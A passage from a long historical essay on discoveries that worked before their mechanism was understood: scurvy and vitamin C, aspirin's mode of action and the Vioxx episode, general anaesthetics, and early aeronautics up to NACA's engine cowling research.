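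Robert Falcon Scott planned his Antarctic expedition of 1901–04 around the theory. His doctors inspected every tin before the cook used it, but a sledging party still came back with scurvy after three weeks. Fresh seal meat and home-grown cress cured the men. Scott concluded that even traces of poison too slight to smell must be dangerous, so for his long southern journey he replaced the usual dried meat with seal meat boiled repeatedly to make it lighter. The boiling destroyed the vitamin C. All three men on that journey developed scurvy, and Ernest Shackleton barely got back.

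On Scott's second expedition, the ration for the journey to the Pole was biscuit, dried meat with fat, butter, sugar, tea and cocoa, none of which contains vitamin C. Edward Evans, who led one of the returning parties, nearly died of scurvy. Scott and his four companions died in 1912. Chick had little doubt that they had scurvy by then, while Idle Words calls the evidence strong but circumstantial, because neither Scott nor the expedition's doctor recorded any symptoms.

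### Guinea pigs

By then two Norwegians, Axel Holst and Theodor Frölich, had found a way to study scurvy in animals. Their government was worried about a disease among sailors that doctors called "ship beriberi", and had asked Holst to investigate. He and Frölich began with pigeons, then wanted a mammal and chose guinea pigs, which happen to be among the few mammals that cannot make vitamin C.

In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich reported that guinea pigs fed only on grain lost weight, bled internally, and had damaged bones and loose teeth, much like people with scurvy. Fresh cabbage, carrots or fruit juice prevented and cured the disease, even though the animals went on eating the same grain. The diet contained no meat, so tainted meat could not be the cause. Drying or long cooking weakened the vegetables' effect. The active substance also passed through a fine membrane, so its molecules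 were fairly small.

Once researchers had an animal that reliably got scurvy, they could measure how well any food prevented it. During the First World War, British troops in the Middle East developed scurvy despite their lime juice, and the army asked the Lister Institute in London for help. Researchers there fed groups of guinea pigs graded doses of each food to find the smallest amount that protected them. Chick, Hume, Skelton and colleagues (1918), in *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons*, reported that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent as lemon juice and that preserved lime juice was useless. One monkey developed severe scurvy on a small daily dose of fresh lime juice and recovered on the same dose of lemon juice.

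Alice Henderson Smith, one of the team, searched the Admiralty's records and found that the *Investigator* had carried lemon juice, while Nares had carried lime juice.

Identifying the substance itself took longer. Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated it in 1928 without being sure what it did. Charles King and his colleague Waugh obtained the same crystals from lemon juice, as *Vitamin C fortification* recounts. By 1932 chemists knew that this was the vitamin that prevents scurvy, and they worked out its structure the following year.

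### Why it took so long

Perhaps the Navy's success removed the reason to ask why lemon juice worked. The switch to limes fits this explanation well. Officials who had seen almost no scurvy for half a century changed the fruit without testing it, which they would hardly have done in 1796.

The success of lemon juice is less convincing as an explanation for the whole delay in finding the cause of scurvy. For three centuries before 1795, scurvy killed sailors in enormous numbers and physicians had good reason to look for the cause, but most of them looked for it in sea air, cold or dirt. After the Navy stopped suffering from scurvy, merchant crews, prisoners and armies still got it, and doctors kept researching the cause, though much of their research was bad. In 1868, for example, a medical journal reported that a researcher in St Petersburg had injected frogs with salt water, seen blotches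 like those of scurvy and blamed salted meat.

The other explanation is that medicine had no concept of a disease caused by something missing. Without that idea, the evidence was confusing. It was far from obvious that fresh limes and bear meat shared an ingredient, or that a cask of lime juice could lack it. The theory that tainted meat caused scurvy was simpler, and it correctly predicted that fresh meat would protect people.

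Some doctors did suggest that scurvy came from something missing in the diet. Johann Bachstrom wrote in 1734 that its only primary cause was going without fresh vegetables. George Budd, a London physician, argued around 1840 that fruit and vegetables supplied a missing part of the diet, and an army surgeon, Oliver, in *Scurvy* (1864), thought the missing part was protein. Jackson and Harley considered a "hypothetical" substance in fresh vegetables, but rejected it. Doctors lacked a good way to decide between these theories. Chick thought that conclusions from patients alone were bound to be uncertain, and that the work sped up once researchers had a suitable animal. The lack of a good test seems the better explanation for the slow progress after 1875, while the Navy's complacency accounts for the change of fruit.

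### The four questions

The guinea pig experiments came 112 years after the Navy adopted lemon juice, and vitamin C was identified 25 years after that. Both delays would be about three centuries longer if counted from the first sailors known to have eaten oranges for scurvy.

Isolating the vitamin required modern chemistry, but anyone in 1800 could have fed guinea pigs on grain, though there was no particular reason to try it. Detecting the mistake over limes required neither chemistry nor animals. A hospital for merchant seamen at Greenwich treated more than a thousand scurvy patients in the 1850s. Repeating Lind's trial there, giving some patients the Navy's lemon juice and others its new lime juice, would probably have revealed the mistake.

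Bacteriology influenced what doctors believed about scurvy, but there is no sign that it drew them away from studying it. The Admiralty neglected the subject around 1860, but in the three decades after the Nares expedition, people looked for the cause and settled on the wrong one.

Researchers took up the question again when prevention failed, first in the Arctic and later among Norwegian sailors and British troops. This fits Mokyr's account better than the steam engine does, because a poorly understood technique had stopped working when conditions changed. The first new explanation made matters worse by leading explorers to distrust fruit and vegetables. The correct explanation was useful almost at once. Army doctors in Serbia cured mild scurvy with sprouted beans, after laboratory work had shown that dried peas and lentils have no effect on scurvy until they germinate. In 1930–31 Augustine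 Courtauld spent five months alone in Greenland on food without vitamin C, plus a dessertspoonful a day of lemon juice that chemists had carefully concentrated, and came home in perfect health.

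## Aspirin, anaesthetics and other drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Aspirin went on sale in 1899 and, unlike the Navy's lime juice, kept working. It relieved pain, fever and inflammation for seventy-two years before anyone could identify the biochemical process responsible. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics for even longer, and pharmacologists still argue about how they work.

### A better version of an old drug

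Salicylic acid, first obtained from willow bark, was a standard treatment for rheumatism by the late nineteenth century, but it upset the stomach. Aspirin is salicylic acid with a small cluster of atoms, an acetyl group, attached. According to *From plant extract to molecular panacea*, Charles Gerhardt made a form of it in 1853 and another chemist, von Gilm, made a pure version in 1859, but neither turned it into a medicine. Felix Hoffmann of the German company Bayer prepared his first pure sample on 10 August 1897. *The mechanism of action of aspirin* (Vane and Botting, 2003) reports that Bayer had assigned him to improve on salicylic acid, and that his father could no longer take it without vomiting.

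Bayer was modifying a molecule that was known to work, so it did not need a theory. Its competitors later did much the same with aspirin. *From NSAIDs to Glucocorticoids and Beyond* describes how companies used aspirin's distinctive set of effects as a model, which led to phenylbutazone in the 1940s, the fenamates in the 1950s and indomethacin in the 1960s.

Scientists did look for an explanation in these years. They found that aspirin interferes with many enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in the body, and at one time or another they proposed that its action on most of these explained its effects. Vane and Botting explain why none of the theories lasted. Most of them required more aspirin than a patient's blood ever contains. How well a drug blocked a given enzyme did not match how well it reduced inflammation. Nobody could say why blocking that enzyme should relieve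 pain or lower a fever.

Harry Collier, a pharmacologist at the drug company Parke-Davis, did some of the most useful work. He spent much of the 1960s studying how aspirin blocks the effects of bradykinin, a substance that causes pain and narrows the airways. *Inhibition of Prostaglandin Synthesis as a Mechanism of Action for Aspirin-like Drugs* (Vane, 1971) begins its reference list with half a dozen of Collier's papers.

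### Vane's experiment

John Vane was a professor of pharmacology at the Royal College of Surgeons in London, where his department taught only graduates and left its staff plenty of time for research. He and Priscilla Piper were studying what the lungs of allergic guinea pigs release during a severe reaction, not trying to explain aspirin. They pumped salt solution through the lungs and then over a series of tissue strips, which each contracted in response to different substances. Vane had developed this method, which could detect substances that broke down within minutes.

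The lungs released prostaglandins, short-lived chemical signals that almost every tissue can make. They also released an unknown substance that made strips of rabbit artery contract. Aspirin blocked the release of the unknown substance and seemed to reduce the prostaglandins too. While writing a review one weekend in 1971, Vane realised that tissues in such experiments released far more prostaglandin than they had contained at the start. The tissues had to be making it during the experiments, so aspirin might be stopping them.

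He tested the idea on the Monday. He ground up guinea pig lung, spun out the debris and divided the remaining liquid among test tubes. To each he added arachidonic acid, the fatty acid from which the body makes prostaglandins, and a drug at one of several concentrations. After half an hour at body temperature, he measured how much prostaglandin had formed. Aspirin, indomethacin and sodium salicylate all reduced the amount, more so at higher doses. Morphine, hydrocortisone and an antihistamine had little or no effect. These three were a good check because doctors already knew that they worked differently from aspirin, even though morphine also relieves pain and hydrocortisone also reduces inflammation.

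Two other papers in the same issue of the journal extended the finding beyond ground-up guinea pig lung. In one, J. B. Smith and A. L. Willis took blood from three colleagues before they swallowed 600 mg of aspirin and again an hour later. Platelets, the cell fragments that start blood clots, released much less prostaglandin in the second sample. The other paper showed the same effect in dog spleen. Researchers already knew that prostaglandins could cause fever and inflammation, and a year later Vane's group showed that the drugs blocked the enzyme at concentrations found in patients' blood. The theory therefore passed all the tests that its predecessors had failed. It also explained why aspirin and similar drugs can all irritate the stomach, since prostaglandins help protect its lining from acid.

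Sodium salicylate fitted less well, because it was the weakest of the three drugs in Vane's test tubes even though doctors had treated rheumatism successfully with salicylates for a century. Vane (1978), in *The mode of action of aspirin-like drugs*, replied to one persistent critic that the theory was "monumentally secure and accepted". He was not a neutral judge, but in 1982 he shared the Nobel prize with Sune Bergström and Bengt Samuelsson, who had worked out much of the chemistry of prostaglandins.

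### Where the date of 1995 comes from

The explanation of how aspirin works dates from 1971. Writers who use aspirin as an example of a drug that long went unexplained, including Zittrain, often date the explanation to 1995, about a quarter of a century too late. After 1971, chemists described in increasing detail how aspirin disables the enzyme now called cyclooxygenase, or COX.

The first big step came in 1975, when Roth and Majerus at Washington University in St. Louis published *The Mechanism of the Effect of Aspirin on Human Platelets*. They made two radioactive versions of aspirin, one labelled on the acetyl group and the other on the rest of the molecule. When they mixed each with platelets, only the acetyl label stuck to the proteins, so aspirin was breaking apart and leaving its acetyl group behind. The label stuck to three proteins, but only one filled up at the low concentrations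 at which aspirin affects platelets. They then gave aspirin to three volunteers. For the next day or two, the volunteers' platelets could take up no label on that protein, because ordinary aspirin had already occupied the site. The capacity returned over about two weeks, as the body replaced its platelets. Roth and Majerus suspected that the protein was cyclooxygenase, and further work soon confirmed it.

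Biochemists later found that the acetyl group attaches to an amino acid known as serine 530, but they still had to work out why this stops the enzyme. Loll, Picot and Garavito (1995), in *The structural basis of aspirin activity inferred from the crystal structure*, used X-rays to map the enzyme after treating it with a close relative of aspirin. The acetyl group blocks the narrow channel through which arachidonic acid reaches the part of the enzyme that converts it. The enzyme as a whole barely changes shape. In a press release about this work, *How aspirin works* (1995), UChicago Medicine announced that the team had revealed the "precise chemical mechanism" of aspirin, which is probably where the later date came from.

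University researchers took all three steps. The US National Institutes of Health, a government agency, paid for the work in St. Louis and Chicago. Bayer had sold aspirin for most of a century, but researchers outside the company found out how it works.

Vane moved to industry only afterwards, when the Wellcome Foundation, a British drug company, made him its research director in 1973. In his short autobiography, *John R. Vane*, he recalled that some friends thought good science was possible only in universities. "Those friends were wrong," he wrote. His group at Wellcome went on to discover prostacyclin, a prostaglandin that widens blood vessels and discourages clotting.

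### Aspirin against blood clots

Doctors noticed that aspirin might prevent clots before anyone knew how. *Advances in Our Understanding of “Resistance” to Antiplatelet Agents* credits the observation to Lawrence Craven, who reported that aspirin might protect people from heart attacks and strokes but might also make them bleed. Understanding the mechanism helped to establish the smallest effective dose, which Craven's observations could not.

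Platelets use cyclooxygenase to make thromboxane, which helps them clump together and narrows blood vessels. Thromboxane was the unknown substance from Vane's guinea pig lungs. Most cells can replace an enzyme that aspirin has disabled, but platelets make almost no new protein, so their enzyme stays disabled for the rest of their lives, about eight days. In 1978 Burch, Stanford and Majerus gave volunteers single doses of aspirin and measured the effect a day later (*Inhibition of Platelet Prostaglandin Synthetase by Oral Aspirin*).

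| Single dose of aspirin | Platelet enzyme disabled after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| 20 mg | 34% |
| 80 mg | 73% |
| 160 mg | 82% |
| 325 mg | 89% |
| 650 mg | more than 95% |

Someone with arthritis might take as much as 4,000 mg of aspirin a day, but even 20 mg a day for six days disabled 61% of the enzyme in platelets. The enzyme in other tissues seemed much less sensitive. This mattered because artery walls make prostacyclin, which opposes clotting, so a large dose of aspirin might block both the substance that promotes clots and the one that prevents them. Burch and colleagues reasoned that the best dose would disable the enzyme in platelets but not elsewhere, and that a small dose should also have fewer side effects.

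They added that only clinical trials could show whether this would help patients, and it did. The review *Aspirin* reports that in people who already have cardiovascular disease, drugs that act on platelets reduce non-fatal heart attacks and strokes by 25% to 30% and deaths from vascular causes by about 15%. William Harvey Research's *Sir John Vane FRS* traces the low-dose idea to the 1971 discovery, but Vane founded that institute, and the work in St. Louis deserves at least as much credit.

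### COX-2 drugs and Vioxx

Around 1991 several groups found that the body has two forms of cyclooxygenase. COX-1 is always present in most tissues and, among other things, protects the stomach. Cells make COX-2 mainly when tissue is inflamed. Aspirin and all the similar drugs then on sale blocked both. Michael Garavito, who led a team in Chicago, recalled that until then the drug industry had agreed that "you couldn't build a better aspirin". Now it seemed possible, because the channel in COX-2 is slightly wider, and chemists could look for molecules that would fit it but not the one in COX-1. They soon developed celecoxib (Celebrex) and rofecoxib, which the American company Merck sold from 1999 as Vioxx.

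In a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, published in 2000, those who took Vioxx had roughly half as many serious stomach complications as those who took naproxen, an older painkiller. They also had at least four times as many heart attacks. Merck argued that Vioxx was harmless to the heart and that naproxen had protected the other group. In a later trial in people who had had colon polyps, those on Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those on a placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. David Graham, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

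The mechanism gave reason to suspect that drugs that block only COX-2 could cause clots. Blood vessels depend largely on COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which prevents clots, whereas platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which promotes them. Blocking only COX-2 therefore reduces prostacyclin but leaves thromboxane. Burch and colleagues had described the balance between the two substances in 1978, before anyone knew there were two COX enzymes. In 1999 Garret FitzGerald's group at the University of Pennsylvania found that COX-2 drugs lowered prostacyclin in healthy volunteers and raised the possibility that they could cause heart attacks.

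But Merck's defence rested on the same science. Naproxen blocks COX-1 in platelets, as aspirin does, so it was reasonable to think it might protect the heart. The mechanism made both readings of the 2000 trial plausible, but it took a comparison with a placebo group to show which was right and how large the danger was. Vane and Botting, reviewing the field a year before the withdrawal, still presented rofecoxib as a drug that reduced inflammation without harming the stomach, and expected people with arthritis to use less aspirin as such drugs improved.

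### General anaesthetics

William Morton, a dentist, demonstrated ether to surgeons in Boston in October 1846, and within a few months hospitals in Europe were using it. The first good clue to how it works came around 1900, when Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently tested many substances on tadpoles. They found that the better a substance dissolves in olive oil, the less of it is needed to stop a tadpole swimming.

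The rule also holds for the gases that anaesthetists use. Let P be the pressure of the gas, in atmospheres, that keeps half of patients from moving when a surgeon cuts, and let S be the gas's solubility in oil, meaning how many times more concentrated it becomes in oil than in the air above it. Then, roughly:

P × S = constant

Halothane works at about 0.0075 atmospheres and has a solubility of about 224, which gives a product of 1.7. Nitrous oxide needs about 1.04 atmospheres and has a solubility of about 1.4, which gives a product of 1.5. The two products are almost equal, even though halothane is nearly 140 times as potent. The rule also explains why nitrous oxide alone is a poor anaesthetic for surgery, since a patient cannot breathe enough of it at ordinary air pressure.

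For most of the twentieth century, researchers supposed that anaesthetics worked by dissolving in the membrane of fatty molecules, or lipids, around each nerve cell and disturbing it. But the disturbance is tiny at the doses patients receive. Warming the membrane by about one degree has a similar effect, and a mild fever does not cause anaesthesia. Solubility in oil also does not always predict a drug's potency. Alcohols with longer molecules dissolve better in oil, but beyond a certain length they stop working as anaesthetics. Etomidate, an injected anaesthetic, exists in two mirror-image forms that dissolve equally well in oil, yet one is more than ten times as potent as the other. That is hard to explain unless the drug fits into something with a definite shape, such as a protein.

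In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb, in London, showed that the correlation between an anaesthetic's potency and its solubility in oil did not prove that anaesthetics act on the membrane. They found that anaesthetics dimmed the light of luciferase, the protein that makes fireflies glow, at about the same concentrations that anaesthetise animals, even with no lipid present. A protein can have an oily pocket, which drugs enter more readily the better they dissolve in oil, so Meyer and Overton's measurements were sound but fitted both a membrane theory and a protein theory.

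Researchers then turned to proteins that control electrical signals in nerve cells. The best-supported target is the GABA-A receptor, which quietens a nerve cell when it binds the chemical messenger GABA. The anaesthetics etomidate and propofol strengthen this effect. When researchers bred mice with a single amino acid changed in one part of the receptor, neither drug stopped the animals pulling away from a painful pinch. This is very direct evidence for a drug target, but it applies to only some anaesthetics. Ketamine, xenon and nitrous oxide have little effect on GABA-A receptors and seem to act largely by blocking another receptor, NMDA, which excites nerve cells.

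Researchers still disagree about whether anaesthetics act only on proteins. In 2020 Scott Hansen's group at Scripps Research in Florida partly revived the lipid theory. The group reported that inhaled anaesthetics break up ordered patches in the cell membrane, which releases an enzyme that then opens a potassium channel and quietens the cell. Fruit flies without the enzyme were harder to anaesthetise. Researchers at Wellesley College reported in 2024 that rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under isoflurane after receiving a drug that stabilises microtubules, part of the internal scaffolding of cells. The experiment was small, and a one-minute delay does not show that microtubules are the main target. Even a complete list of targets would not explain how changes in single cells make a person unconscious, and neuroscientists have no agreed theory of consciousness.

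Anaesthetists have managed well without knowing why anaesthetics work. Chemists designed halothane in the 1950s so that it would not catch fire or explode, as ether could, and they did not need to know where it acted in the brain. Better monitoring and training made operations much safer. Anaesthetists can largely judge the dose from the patient's pulse, breathing and blood oxygen.

### What the law requires

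Drug companies have no legal duty to find out how their products work. American law has required them to show that a new drug is safe since 1938, and to show through well-controlled studies that it is effective since 1962. The FDA requires the label to summarise the mechanism of action if it is known. If it isn't, the company must say so. According to the label for modafinil, which doctors prescribe to keep people awake, the way the drug promotes wakefulness "is unknown".

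The law requires trials of a drug but not an explanation of how it works, and there is a good reason for this. Requiring an explanation would have kept ether out of operating theatres to this day, and the harm from Vioxx came to light through the kind of trial that the law does require. But this also means that a company can start selling a drug without explaining it and gains no legal advantage from doing so.

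Most modern drugs have a known target. The best available figures come from *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané et al., 2012), which estimates that 7% of approved drugs have no known primary target and up to 18% lack a well-defined mechanism. The second figure is higher because researchers can know which protein a drug binds to without knowing why that helps the patient.

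### Is it better to search without a mechanism?

Researchers look for new drugs in two main ways. In a target-based search, they choose a protein they believe is involved in a disease and look for a molecule that acts on it. In phenotypic screening, they try molecules on cells or animals and keep those that produce the change they want, even if they don't know why. From the 1980s, when gene cloning made it practical to study single proteins, companies put most of their effort into target-based searches.

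In *How were new medicines discovered?*, Swinney and Anthony (2011) examined the 259 drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008. They classed 75 as first in class, meaning that each worked through a new molecular mechanism. Fifty of these were small molecules and 25 were biologics, such as antibodies. Phenotypic screening had produced 28 of the 50 small molecules, and target-based searches only 17. Since companies had been concentrating on targets, knowing the mechanism in advance seemed to have produced few new kinds of drug for the effort.

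The result was reversed for "follower" drugs, which work in the same way as an existing drug. Target-based searches had found 83 of these and phenotypic screening had found 30. This is roughly what Mokyr's account would predict, since knowing the mechanism makes a success easier to extend, even if the success came from trial and error.

Three scientists at the drug company Novartis repeated the count in 2014, using all 113 first-in-class drugs approved from 1999 to 2013, and got a different answer. They credited target-based searches with 78 of the drugs, 45 of them small molecules and 33 biologics. Another 33 came from searches without a target, but they objected to calling all of these phenotypic screening. In 25 cases, researchers had started from a compound with known effects, often from a plant, as Bayer did with aspirin. Only eight came from testing large numbers of compounds to see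 what they did.

The Novartis scientists' better objection was that drugs found without a target had taken a median of 25 years from the first published idea to approval, and 29 of the 33 had originated before about 1985. The approvals that Swinney and Anthony counted therefore partly reflected how laboratories worked in the 1970s, when they had little choice. The Novartis scientists worked for a company that had invested in targets, but their point about dates does not depend on how screening is defined.

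Neither count includes failed projects, so neither can show which method succeeds more often for the same money. But both show that searching without a mechanism has produced dozens of new kinds of drug, and that a company that searches this way is not being foolish or lazy.

### The four questions

Vane explained how aspirin works 74 years after Hoffmann synthesised it. General anaesthetics still lack a full explanation after 180 years, although Meyer and Overton found part of the answer after just over fifty.

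The tools needed to explain aspirin arrived late. Bergström purified the first prostaglandins only in the late 1950s, according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*, and *The Role of Prostaglandins in Different Types of Cancer* dates the first supplies large enough for pharmacological studies to between 1962 and 1966. Vane developed his tissue-strip method in the same period. Aspirin's success can therefore account for at most ten of the more than seventy years it took to find the answer. With anaesthetics, by contrast, chemists had pure luciferase by the 1950s, so somebody could have challenged the membrane theory well before 1984. Researchers probably neglected the question in a sense, because a neat correlation had made them too confident in a theory it did not prove.

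There is some evidence that aspirin's success drew effort away from studying how it works, since companies spent decades developing similar drugs. But the industry also helped that research. Collier studied the mechanism while working for a drug company, and indomethacin, one of the similar drugs, gave Vane a second, stronger drug on which to test his idea. There is also no sign that industry hired away academics who might have found the answer sooner.

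Vane came to the question of how aspirin works through research on allergic reactions, not because aspirin had failed or the development of similar drugs had stalled. His answer was still useful, because it gave doctors a reason to try small daily doses against clots and gave chemists a target for which they designed Celebrex, which is still on sale, and Vioxx.

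## Aircraft and the public laboratories that studied flight

Scientists explained the aeroplane much sooner after its invention than they did the steam engine or aspirin, and governments paid for part of the work. Wilbur and Orville Wright made the first powered flight in December 1903. Britain set up a government committee to study flight in 1909, and the United States followed in 1915. By about 1919, a designer who knew the theory could calculate the lift of a wing before anyone built it.

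### What the Wrights measured

The Wrights designed their first gliders with an accepted formula, which the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story* sets out:

lift = C × k × S × V²

S is the area of the wing in square feet and V is the speed of the air in miles per hour. The number k is the force, in pounds, of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a square foot of flat plate facing it. C is the wing's lift as a fraction of the force on a flat plate of the same area facing the same wind, and it depends on the wing's shape and angle. The usual value of k, 0.005, came from John Smeaton, the engineer who had improved Newcomen's engine. The values of C came from Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot. The formula only summarised measurements, so the Wrights could not use it to explain why a wing lifts or to predict C for a shape that nobody had tested.

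Their 1901 glider produced a third of the lift they had predicted, according to NASA. NASA's *1901 bicycle tests* describes how they first looked for the error by mounting a model wing and a flat plate on a free-turning wheel and riding it through Dayton on a bicycle. The model also lifted less than Lilienthal's data implied, but the conditions were hard to control, so the brothers built a wind tunnel. They tried about 200 shapes to get the apparatus working, then began formal tests of 38 models on 22 November. Their balance compared the lift of each model directly with the force on a flat plate, so they could find C without knowing k.

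The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission reports that by mid-December the Wrights had found, to their surprise, that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct. The value of k was too high, and the brothers settled on 0.0033, close to the modern value of 0.00326. Correcting k accounts for only about half of the missing lift. Much of the rest came from the shape of the wing, because Lilienthal's figures were for wings shaped differently from theirs. The Wrights now had the best wing data in the world and used it to design their 1902 glider and the powered aeroplane. They could choose a good wing from their tables but had no way to calculate one.

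### How a wing lifts

Air moves faster over the top of a wing than under it because of circulation. People often say instead that the air above must speed up because it has further to go over the curved surface and has to reach the back at the same time as the air below. Starr points out in *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*, a book review, that this is wrong, because nothing makes the two streams arrive together.

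1. Where air moves faster in a steady flow, its pressure is lower. If the air above the wing is faster, the air below pushes up harder than the air above pushes down.
2. This flow is the sum of two simpler ones, a uniform stream and a flow that circles the wing, backwards over the top and forwards underneath. No air actually travels round the wing. The circling part is the difference between the real flow and the plain stream.
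3. To measure it, draw a loop around the wing, multiply the speed of the air along each short piece of the loop by the length of that piece, and add up the results. The total is the circulation.
4. The lift then follows from a short formula:

lift per unit span = air density × speed × circulation

The wing's sharp rear edge fixes the amount of circulation. Without circulation, air from below would have to turn round that edge at infinite speed, and only one amount lets the air leave it smoothly. For a thin flat wing, that amount equals π × the wing's width from front to back × speed × the sine of the wing's angle to the air. A wing measuring two metres from front to back, tilted at 5° and moving at 50 metres per second, has a circulation of about 27 square metres per second. In air with a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, each metre of span produces about 1,640 newtons of lift, enough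 to hold up 167 kilograms.

In 1902 Wilhelm Kutta, a German mathematician, calculated the lift of a thin arched wing like Lilienthal's, and in 1906 Nikolai Joukowski in Moscow derived the general formula for lift. Frederick Lanchester, an English car maker, reached the idea independently and published it in 1907, explaining it mostly in words.

Their formula treats a wing as if it had no ends. Ludwig Prandtl, a professor at Göttingen, accounted for the ends in work published in 1918 and 1919. Air under a wing flows round the tips towards the lower pressure above, and leaves a vortex trailing behind each tip. The vortices make the air around the wing sink slightly. This tilts the wing's lift backwards, and the backward part of the force is drag. In Prandtl's theory, doubling a wing's span cuts this drag to a quarter, for the same lift and speed, if the lift is spread along the span in the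 way that minimises drag.

### Why British mathematicians objected

German experts widely accepted the circulation theory of lift by the First World War, but British experts did not. David Bloor, in *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* (2011), traces the disagreement to two traditions. The British followed Lord Rayleigh, a Cambridge physicist, who studied flows that break away from the edges of a wing and leave a pocket of dead air behind it. This theory predicted far too little lift, but according to Chicago Reference's description of Bloor's book, the British resisted the German theory for more than a decade even after they discovered the failings of their own.

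Critics had a serious objection to Kutta and Joukowski's theory, which relied on circulation but assumed air without friction. Lord Kelvin had proved that a frictionless fluid starting from rest never acquires any circulation. Mathematicians trained at Cambridge wanted to derive lift from the equations for a fluid with friction, which nobody could solve for a wing. Prandtl came from a tradition called technical mechanics, in which engineers would accept a simplified model if it gave the right numbers. He could also partly answer the objection, because he had argued in 1904 that friction matters mainly in a thin layer of air next to a surface. When a wing starts to move, that layer sheds a whirlpool at the rear edge and leaves an equal and opposite circulation around the wing. Some critics admitted that the theory was surprisingly accurate and that they could not explain why.

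National feeling may have played a part, since one of Bloor's chapter titles quotes the remark "We have nothing to learn from the Hun". But it can't be the whole reason, because British experts had been just as cool towards Lanchester, an Englishman, before the war.

The success of aeroplanes had little to do with this delay. The mathematicians were studying why wings lift all along, with a government committee's support, but for years they backed the wrong theory. Manufacturers did build tens of thousands of aeroplanes without worrying about the question, according to Flying magazine.

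### A committee with $5,000 a year

American supporters of aeronautical research had watched Europe build laboratories while Congress refused to fund one. In 1915 Charles Walcott, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, asked for an unpaid committee on the British model, a request too modest to refuse. *Model Research* (Roland, 1985) describes how Walcott's allies attached the proposal to a naval spending bill, which passed on 3 March. The new National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) had twelve members and $5,000 a year. Its task was to study the problems of flight scientifically, "with a view to their practical solution". *Engineer in Charge* (Hansen, 1987) notes that the secretary's salary left $3,800 for everything else in the first year. By 1930 the annual budget was $1.3 million.

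NACA opened its Langley laboratory in Virginia in 1920, with a wind tunnel that Schultz (2003), in *Crafting flight*, describes as a replica of a ten-year-old British design. Like every tunnel of the time, it gave misleading results for small models. Air flows round a model as it flows round a full-size wing only if a quantity called the Reynolds number is the same for both:

Reynolds number = air density × speed × size ÷ viscosity

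A one-tenth scale model would need air ten times as fast, which would be faster than sound. Max Munk, a former student of Prandtl's whom NACA hired from Germany in 1921, proposed making the air denser instead, since a one-tenth scale model behaves like the full-size aircraft at ten times normal pressure. He designed a tunnel inside a steel tank that could hold air at up to 21 times normal pressure.

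Munk used the tunnel, which began operating in 1922, to test his own theory of wing sections, the shapes seen when a wing is cut from front to back. Langley's engineers later tested whole families of sections, changing the curvature or thickness slightly from one model to the next, much as Smeaton had varied the parts of his model steam engine. They published the results as a catalogue. In one family, each section's name describes its shape. NACA 2412 has a maximum curvature of 2% of the wing's front-to-back width, four-tenths of the way back, and a maximum thickness of 12% of that width. A designer could look up how a wing with that section would behave and copy the shape.

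### The engine cowling

NACA's best-known success began with a question at its first conference for manufacturers, in 1926. Many aircraft had radial engines, whose cylinders stick out like spokes so that passing air can cool them, but the exposed cylinders cause a lot of drag. Someone in the audience asked how far a metal cover, or cowling, could extend over the cylinders before the engine overheated. Langley was finishing a wind tunnel 20 feet across, driven by two submarine engines, that could test a full-size engine and propeller.

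By September 1928 the engineers had a cowling that covered almost the whole engine and still let it cool. NACA reported that it cut drag by 60%. The cowling raised the top speed of a Curtiss Hawk from 118 to 137 miles per hour, according to Hansen's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*. In February 1929 a Lockheed aircraft fitted with one crossed the United States in a record 18 hours and 13 minutes. Others had already made cruder cowlings, though, and each aircraft needed its own fitting. Hansen thinks the results would have been much less impressive if NACA had tested certain other aircraft.

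The engineers had found this cowling by systematically trying shapes, and it worked so soon that they did not have to understand why. In 1933, new tunnel tests gave drag figures that nobody at Langley could explain, and further data made the contradictions worse. Theodore Theodorsen, a Norwegian-born physicist who led a small group there, had warned two years earlier that a science could grow "on a purely empirical basis" only for a limited time.

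Theodorsen suspected that the blunt rear of the engine housing was distorting the measurements. His team built a full-size model with a dummy engine, heated one cylinder electrically, and measured the air pressure inside and outside the cowling. They found that the early cowlings had cooled the engine by letting through far too much air, which caused drag inside the cowling. Much less air was enough if the cowling had a small exit and close-fitting plates to steer the air over the cylinders. A good cowling could keep an engine cooler than no cowling. The new designs had about the same external drag as the old ones, but far less total drag. Hansen doubts that cowling research at Langley would have recovered without Theodorsen or someone with similar mathematical ability.

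### What public money paid for

A manufacturer might well have developed the cowling. Some Lockheed engineers reportedly claimed that Lockheed had used the idea first, and engineers at Vought had apparently worked out on their own what was wrong with the early designs. A company seems less likely to have paid for the catalogue of wing sections. Every aircraft builder could use it, so the company would have received only a small part of the benefit, consistent with Arrow's argument about research.

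Few manufacturers could have justified buying NACA's equipment either. In 1929, after the success of the cowling, Congress approved a wind tunnel large enough for a complete aeroplane, which cost almost $1 million. A company needed answers about the next aircraft it hoped to sell, whereas NACA could spend years on problems common to all aircraft.

NACA also published most of what it found, in more than 16,000 reports over 43 years. It did not patent the cowling, and it sent blueprints to manufacturers for comment before the work was finished. From 1931 a company could pay NACA to test its own design if no other laboratory could do the tests. The company had to pay double the estimated cost, and NACA kept the right to publish the results. Roland points out that these fees favoured large manufacturers over small ones.

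The value of NACA's research is hard to estimate. Joseph Ames, NACA's chairman, claimed in 1933 that each dollar spent on it saved ten dollars a year in aviation costs. Roland accepts that the return was sizable but distrusts the figures. He also warns that the people best able to judge NACA depended on its help and had reason to praise it in public. Its secretary, John Victory, copied compliments from incoming letters onto cards and quoted them whenever the budget was in danger. The cards eventually filled more than two feet of drawers.

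### The critics and the jet engine

In December 1930 Frank Tichenor, the editor of *Aero Digest*, wrote that NACA had the finest laboratories in the world but had produced hardly one project of scientific value. He called its work "mere weighing and measuring" and said the cowling was development rather than science. Munk probably supplied some of Tichenor's arguments. He had left NACA after bitter quarrels with its engineers, and by 1930 he was a consulting editor at the magazine.

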